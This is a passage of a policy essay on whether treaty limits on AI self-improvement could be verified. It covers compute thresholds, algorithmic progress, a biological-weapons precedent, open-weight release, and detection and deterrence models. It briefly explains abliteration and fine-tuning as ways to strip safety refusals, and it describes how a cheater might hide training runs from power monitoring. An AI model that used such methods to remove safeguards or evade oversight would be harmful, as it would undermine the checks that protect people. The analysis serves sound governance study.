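Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Optimism seems justified for large organisations, since several of the mechanisms already exist in other industries. It is much harder to justify for work on a single server. Some of the measures that might help there, such as monitoring researchers' devices, would be dangerous in the hands of a repressive government, as Scher also warns.

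### A treaty with a 16-chip limit

Scher's paper builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would limit compute as follows. The times assume that 16 H100s run at half their top speed using low-precision arithmetic.

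| Activity | Limit in operations | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs advance approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Forbidden post-training of models made before the treaty | Above 10^23 | 73 days |
| All other forbidden training | Above 10^24 | 2 years |

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit is therefore well below the size they are confident inspectors could find, and they acknowledge it would be hard to enforce.

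The eight-chip server is half the permitted size, so its owner would not have to declare it. At the speed assumed in the table, it would reach the level that requires approval in about 15 days. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed, as in the earlier examples, it would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in a month, just under that level. Intology's long run on small models came to about 6 × 10^21 operations at the same slower speed. Under the compute rules alone, either project would be legal and unmonitored. A longer or faster run would need approval, but no inspector would be monitoring the server to notice it.

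The treaty's research rules would have to cover the rest. They restrict decentralised training, better AI chips, and new training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

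The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. This gap matters for self-improvement because an agent that rewrites its own software, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, would seem to fall outside the definition. Scher and colleagues would probably want to close the gap, since their commentary says the ban should also cover better ways of running a model.

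By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, so the treaty would only limit further training of them. They consider it feasible to prevent large modifications. The eight-chip server would need about five months to reach the limit of 10^23 operations at the speed in the table, or about a year at the slower speed. The limit therefore gives some protection against someone using enormous amounts of reinforcement learning to improve a downloaded model. But an agent on PostTrainBench uses only about 1.4 × 10^19 operations to post-train a small model, about 1/7,000 of the limit.

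Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, partly because models at the time did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much just by running. That assumption is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could advance research this way, governments would have to monitor how people ran them as well as how they trained them, which would be far more intrusive.

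Scher and colleagues also list the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They say governments could also abuse the monitoring, but they think uncontrolled superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre. The threat might deter a government with a large data centre, but it would not deter someone using an undiscovered server.

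### How long a compute limit would last

Any fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may one day want to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. By then, chips may have spread too widely, dangerous models may have become cheap to train or may already exist, or politics may stand in the way. Barnett thinks governments could recover from some of these developments. If someone found a way to defeat chip monitoring, for instance, inspectors could switch to stricter methods. But algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

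Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 operations today and inspectors monitor training above 10^22. The requirement would have to fall a thousandfold to escape monitoring. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes

*t* = ln(1,000) / ln(*g*) years.

The table gives the result for three rates, along with smaller and larger margins.

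| Fall needed to escape monitoring | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

Making the margin ten times larger adds only about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. A government that wanted more time would therefore gain more by slowing algorithmic progress than by lowering the threshold.

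The middle rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The highest comes from Scher's blog post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. A reader objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later developers could match them with far less. The reader expected that excluding these two models would bring the estimate close to earlier ones. The objection is a persuasive criticism of sixtyfold as a general rate. But later developers may really be able to match an inefficient model with far less compute, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a capability will keep requiring a lot of compute just because the first model to have it did.

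The same arithmetic applies to cluster size. To give the same assurance, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single chip after about two and a half years if yearly progress is threefold, or about a year and a half if it is sixfold. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research.

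Progress is less regular than the formula implies. It could be slower for someone with few chips, because some improvements help only in large training runs. It could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could use up much of a margin before anyone could change the treaty.

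Releasing the weights of a dangerous model can remove the margin altogether, because others can then run it without the compute needed to train it. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster within the treaty's limit could just about run one.

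Keeping the model private is safer but does not fully solve the problem. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the developer saves many versions along the way. Even an honest developer who deleted them all could not prove it to a rival government. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of such models.

This argument depends on a broad definition of danger. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if someone could modify it to help develop a harmful successor, even if it is harmless now. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model meets this definition. A critic could also object that it might justify restricting almost any good model. Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early.

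For now, Barnett recommends steps more modest than a ban. For example, governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent chips in large data centres instead. This would address the private server better than most of Scher's mechanisms, since a cloud company can see who its customers are and how much computing they use. It wouldn't affect chips that people already own.

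### What the Biological Weapons Convention shows

Governments have already tried to ban dangerous work that a few people can do in an ordinary laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and an inspector would often have to judge what the work was for, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The convention's members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

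The Soviet Union helped to draw up the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop weapons. The programme, which also included military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Britain learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Scientists then mapped the victims of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

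The programme had factories, thousands of witnesses and a fatal accident, yet the government concealed its true size for well over a decade. Much of the decisive evidence came from an insider, which supports Scher's view that whistleblowers matter most. This is a discouraging precedent for detecting small AI projects, which have few insiders or none.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence about small laboratories, because regular inspections might well have exposed such a large programme. A closer parallel is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo in 1993. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. The authorities did not discover that the cult had released anthrax until after its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

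The analogy between biological weapons and AI fails in several ways, most of which make AI harder to police. Germs can leave traces in soil, equipment and patients, but a copied model leaves nothing similar for an inspector to sample. Laboratories restrict access to the most dangerous cultures, while anyone can download a strong open model. Most governments also saw little military value in biological weapons, and the United States gave up its own in 1969. By contrast, improving AI models is a profitable business and a normal subject for a doctoral thesis.

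AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a sample without much outside help, but someone who finds a better training method usually still needs a large cluster to build a frontier model with it, and inspectors can watch those clusters. This advantage will last only as long as frontier models need that much compute.

### Options for open weights

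Governments could require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes tiered release standards, under which a developer could publish a model more openly the more it had shown the model to be safe. Government safety institutes would lead efforts to set the risk thresholds. Tests for self-improvement would have to include versions of the model that the testers had trained further.

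A stricter rule would make developers withhold the weights of any model above a set threshold and sell access instead. The threshold would need to be based on capability rather than training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on post-training and on data from other models, which many rules don't count. A small model that learned from a stronger one could be very capable and still fall well below a compute threshold.

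Withholding models also requires international agreement. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so a purely American or European rule would leave it available. Even with an agreement, somebody could steal the weights. Scher doubts that AI companies could keep them from a well-resourced government.

Developers could also try to publish models with safeguards that resist removal. The Centre for Future Generations wants sustained investment in tamper-resistant designs and in unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model). Safeguards have a poor record so far. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that users can bypass built-in safeguards with further training or cleverly worded requests. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request and edits the weights to suppress it.

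Unlearning is especially difficult for the skills behind self-improvement. A developer might remove knowledge of a poison without making the model much worse at other things, but the skills needed to train a model are mostly ordinary programming and mathematics. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. Such a model would probably be a poor programming assistant. Scher also concedes that nobody can currently prove an upper limit on what a model can do.

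The remaining option is to accept small-scale work and monitor only frontier development. The draft treaty partly does this by leaving training below 10^22 operations unmonitored, as long as it involves no banned research. People could keep experimenting at home and inspectors could concentrate on large clusters, but small-scale work may not stay harmless.

### The case for open release

All restrictions on open models have drawbacks. Özcan and colleagues credit these models with enabling breakthrough research and giving more people access to powerful tools. Governments broadly agree. In May the G7 (2026) published a *Vision on AI Openness*, and a text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls openness "an essential contributor to our economies". European governments also worry that without open models they would depend on a few foreign companies.

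Open models also matter for verification. Fudan's replication tests, PostTrainBench and the experiments that taught a Qwen model to post-train other models all used open weights. Without open models, outsiders would know about self-improvement mainly from what AI companies chose to publish.

Academic researchers would lose the most under the draft treaty. A university with more than 16 H100s would have to declare them and accept monitoring. It would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10^22 operations. Publishing a paper describing a much better training method could be illegal. The treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations and some other work, but researchers often can't tell in advance whether a new method will make models safer, more capable or both.

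The Paris Call reflects this conflict but does not resolve it. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers acknowledge the risk from "the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration" and the importance of addressing it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes". The passage does not commit them to test a model before publishing it or to withhold one that fails, and the governments make no promise about open weights. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish open models, signed the text, but Moonshot and Amazon, which make the strongest Chinese and American open models respectively, did not.

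The best compromise is probably to test the strongest models before release, withhold the weights of the few that could do dangerous research after further training, and leave small-scale academic work alone. A developer that is about to publish a model is much easier to find than the people who later download it. Universities would lose access to the withheld weights but could keep working with all other models. The compromise would need Chinese developers to take part, and it would not affect models people have already downloaded.

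## Deciding whether verification is good enough

No inspection system could find every server on which someone is improving a downloaded model, but arms-control treaties have never met that standard either. In a Cold War study of verification, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote that total certainty is unobtainable and that governments have to decide how much evasion would matter. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for Congress, the United States has called a treaty verifiable if the country could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. A few extra hidden missiles might breach a treaty without changing the military balance, so the treaty could be worth having even if inspectors would probably miss them.

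This standard leaves a lot of room for politics. In the 1970s the United States asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which meant more on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. Politicians have also used verification as an excuse to block treaties they did not want. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* recounts that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. Anyone who calls a rule on self-improvement unverifiable should therefore explain which breach inspectors would miss and how much harm it would do.

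### What would count as a significant quantity

Nuclear inspectors express the standard in numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. This conversion time is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors should detect a diversion within about the same time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency may accept slower detection in countries where it has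 concluded there is no undeclared nuclear work. It aims for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

For self-improvement, a significant quantity would be the amount of undeclared computing that might be enough to build a dangerous successor. Governments have not agreed on a figure. One candidate is 10^26 operations, which is more than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models. MIRI's draft treaty forbids training above 10^24. The table gives rough conversion times for four kinds of cheater, assuming the same chip as the earlier examples.

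| What the cheater has | What remains to be done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model that can already do the research | Install the model and start it | Hours to days |
| A strong open-weight model and 1,000 chips | 10^24 operations of post-training | 29 days |
| 40,000 unregistered chips | A training run of 10^26 operations | 72 days |
| 10,000 unregistered chips | A training run of 10^26 operations | 290 days |

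Like the IAEA's figures, these times assume that the cheater has already tested the method. The second row also assumes that 10^24 operations of post-training would be enough, which nobody has shown.

The nuclear quantities depend on physics and change little, but algorithmic progress would keep shrinking the AI equivalent. Inspectors would also have to add up small diversions, as the IAEA does. An operator that hid 2% of the chip time at a 100,000-chip site would accumulate about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year.

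Governments need time to act on a finding. If a successor takes 72 days to train and governments need a month to agree on a response, a finding on day 60 comes too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the available time could shrink. In the model, two countries have paused AI development, and the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. It needs 12 months to catch up with the leader if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years, because it has kept adding chips in the meantime. The leader's visible advantage is the same in both cases. A response that was fast enough when the countries signed could therefore become too slow without anyone breaking the rules.

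### How likely detection has to be

The prospect of detection can also prevent a breach. Suppose a government gains *G* from a breach that nobody detects in time, and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the rule. If the probability of detection is *p*, the average result of cheating is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which means

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

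Inspectors need to catch more than a fifth of breaches (*p* > 0.2) if *L* is four times *G*, and more than four fifths (*p* > 0.8) if *G* is four times *L*.

A government that expected a decisive lead would probably be closer to the second case. It might hope for military or economic dominance, which would let it ignore sanctions, so *L* would be smaller too. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the same condition and argues that inspectors should aim higher when a cheater expects great benefits from a frontier model. A government that feared losing control of the AI it built would see less to gain, but counting on a rival to have that fear would be unwise.

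Verification can reduce *G* as well as raise *p*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a cheater under inspection would find it harder to build a large lead, so cheating would be worth less. If inspections cut *G* from four times *L* to *L*, the required detection rate would fall from 80% to 50%.

The required detection rates of 20% and 80% are high enough only if governments act on every breach that inspectors find. If they respond to only half, and the cheater keeps the gain in the other half, the required rates double to 40% and 160%, and the second is impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but doesn't specify what response would deter a violation. A treaty would also have to settle who decides whether an activity is illegal. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, counts this among the fundamental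 questions about verification.

In Gan's model, a country responds to detected cheating by resuming development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other finds out in time. *G* is therefore 0.7 and *L* is 1.5, so a detection rate of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would choose in the model. Gan made up the payoffs for illustration, but in practice too, a detection rate that deters a calculating rival gives little protection against one that misjudges the odds.

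The threat to resume development may also be empty. When Gan assumes that a race would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Governments that believe a race would be catastrophic therefore need a penalty they would be willing to impose. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

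Parshall's figures give an idea of how many inspections a higher detection rate would require. They apply to a cheater who splits a training run across small groups of chips and hides each group behind the electricity meter of a much larger American business. The table gives Parshall's central estimates of the inspections needed per year to find at least one group within two years, in the inspectors' worst case.

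| Size of the hidden run | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10^26 operations | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10^27 operations | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% less than doubles the work, but looking for runs a tenth as large multiplies it by five to nine, because a smaller run can be hidden in fewer places. The choice of significant quantity therefore affects the workload far more than the choice of detection rate. Parshall assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips and that the government trusts the data from its own grid, but inspectors in a rival country could not rely on either assumption.

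### Combining imperfect checks

Inspectors could achieve a high detection rate by combining several mediocre checks. Suppose power sensors, re-running declared work, and whistleblowers would each catch 40% of breaches. If the checks fail independently, a cheater gets past all three with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so together they catch about 78%. A fourth, equally good check would raise this to 87%. But if the trick that defeats one check also defeats the others, all three together still catch only 40%. A 40% detection rate is twice what is needed when *L* is four times *G*, but half what is needed when *G* is four times *L*.

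Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". This seems right for sensors and whistleblowers, since disguising a chip's power use would not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are less independent of each other, because a small, loyal team or a switch to AI labour would weaken both. For self-improvement, using both may therefore be little more effective than using one.

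Repeating a check doesn't always help either. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether power readings taken over five-minute periods would reveal training that an operator was trying to conceal. With enough readings, the test would catch most of the runs, but it would miss 25 of them however long inspectors watched. The methods of concealment that made detection harder also slowed the training or made it less effective.

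A cheater will also choose the place with the weakest checks. If inspectors would catch 78% of breaches at declared data centres but only 20% at hidden sites, the deterrence condition should use 20%, and better checks at the declared sites would not change that figure.

### When a rival faces the same choice

The deterrence condition assumes that a breach is tempting. In November 2026 Conitzer used a simple game to examine when a party would want to start RSI if its rival had the same choice. A party that starts RSI gains a benefit of 1, and each RSI process does expected damage *r* to both parties. The table shows one party's payoff.

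| Risk | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, second process adds no risk | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When *r* is 1/4, both parties start RSI and both benefit, so neither has a reason to want a ban. When *r* is 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. When *r* is 3/2 and the risks add up, a party harms itself by starting, so one that understood the risk would hold back even without a treaty.

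The last row describes a world in which RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second process makes things no worse. A party is then better off holding back if its rival does, but if the rival has started, it may as well start too and at least get the benefit. Conitzer compares the parties to neighbours in a shared house that may be extremely flammable, who might both keep lighting candles out of habit even after the only candles on sale have become dangerously large. AI companies may likewise expect everyone to continue with RSI because everyone continued with less dangerous work.

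The amount of verification needed differs between these cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a party that discovers a breach starts RSI too. A party that starts secretly then gains 1/4 if it stays hidden and loses 1/2 if it is discovered, so inspectors have to detect more than a third of breaches to deter them. In the candle case, the parties need reassurance rather than deterrence. A party that starts loses 1/2 whatever its rival does. A party that holds back loses 3/2 if its rival has secretly started and nothing otherwise, so holding back is better as long as the chance of a secret start is below one third.

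Conitzer thinks nobody yet understands the risks of RSI, so two governments could easily disagree about *r*. A government that puts *r* at 1/4 would see no reason to sign an agreement that the other considers essential. Research that narrowed the gap between their estimates might do more to help them agree than better sensors. A well-defined red line would also help because, as Conitzer notes, it could turn a gradual process into a definite choice.

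### When to lift the limits

Governments would be more willing to accept limits if they knew how the limits could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a country could leave before the treaty had achieved its goal.

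Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI by four criteria: how accurately they track the risk, whether countries can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer, and developers could spend the time preparing to race afterward. An absence of AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one, and a lack of accidents under the limits is weak evidence about what would happen without limits. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the risk best, although experts would have to agree on how much progress is enough.

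Finke recommends that China and the NATO countries sign an agreement to cap training compute. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider building one.

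Deferring the conditions makes sense because nobody can yet write good ones, but the inspections may not remain adequate for five years. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to about 32 months, and a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research extends it to about 25 months. The exact lengths depend on invented payoffs, but the underlying problem is that chips accumulate during a pause. A five-year agreement would have the same problem unless it also limited the number of new chips.

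### The case against inspection

The oldest objection is that inspection is a form of spying. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft be allowed to photograph each other's territory. According to SIPRI, the plan might have eased real fears of a surprise attack, but it would also have given American planners the targets they lacked for a nuclear strike, so the Soviet Union refused.

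AI inspectors could do similar damage by learning how a company trains its models. If the method leaked, rivals could catch up sooner and governments would have less time to respond to a breach. Baker and colleagues want to protect secrets with technology that checks confidential work without revealing it, but much of this technology isn't ready. Until it is, inspectors could count chips and measure power use, which would expose less confidential information but provide weaker evidence of compliance.

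An inspectorate could also become too powerful, especially if it could shut down data centres as well as monitor them. To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues propose leaving small-scale computing alone and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

A country that leads in AI may still need a treaty, because its lead may not last long enough and could itself be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, the United States could control frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. But in Gan's model, a leader that is six months ahead can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also warn that adversaries who saw American AI as a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action. They suggest that the United States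 could lower this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Inspections would be one way to support such a promise.

Finally, a rule that only honest countries follow could give the others an advantage. MIRI accepts that if adoption were only partial, the most cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a government can exploit a treaty that has no inspections. Inspections weaken this objection because they give honest countries a warning they would otherwise lack, and a right to withdraw lets them act on it. The objection remains strong for any work that inspectors have little chance of finding.

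### An agreement without the United States or China

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that the factories need. Countries outside the agreement would struggle to replace worn-out chips. But MIRI's plan depends on both the United States and China joining.

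If China stayed out of an agreement, the United States and its allies could still inspect one another's data centres and withhold chips and equipment from China. But China could keep developing AI with the chips it already had or could make itself, so the members could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

If the United States stayed out, the other countries would lose most of their leverage. In theory the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could cut off essential supplies to the United States, but Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and none of the three is likely to do so. The agreement would also leave out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models.

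A group that included neither country couldn't stop a frontier developer. It could ban AI systems from building their own successors on its territory, which would prevent foreign companies from moving such work there. It could also require cloud companies to report unusually large customers, and refuse to import AI services from companies that did not accept independent audits. MIRI expects such measures to have drawbacks, because researchers may move abroad and companies will complain about less careful competitors.

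Such a group could help most by trying out inspections on its own data centres. Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods still need years of research and development. The countries that signed the Call for Control would give up little by starting this work now, since few of them have a frontier developer to slow down. If the United States and China later wanted an agreement, they could choose from methods that had already been tested.
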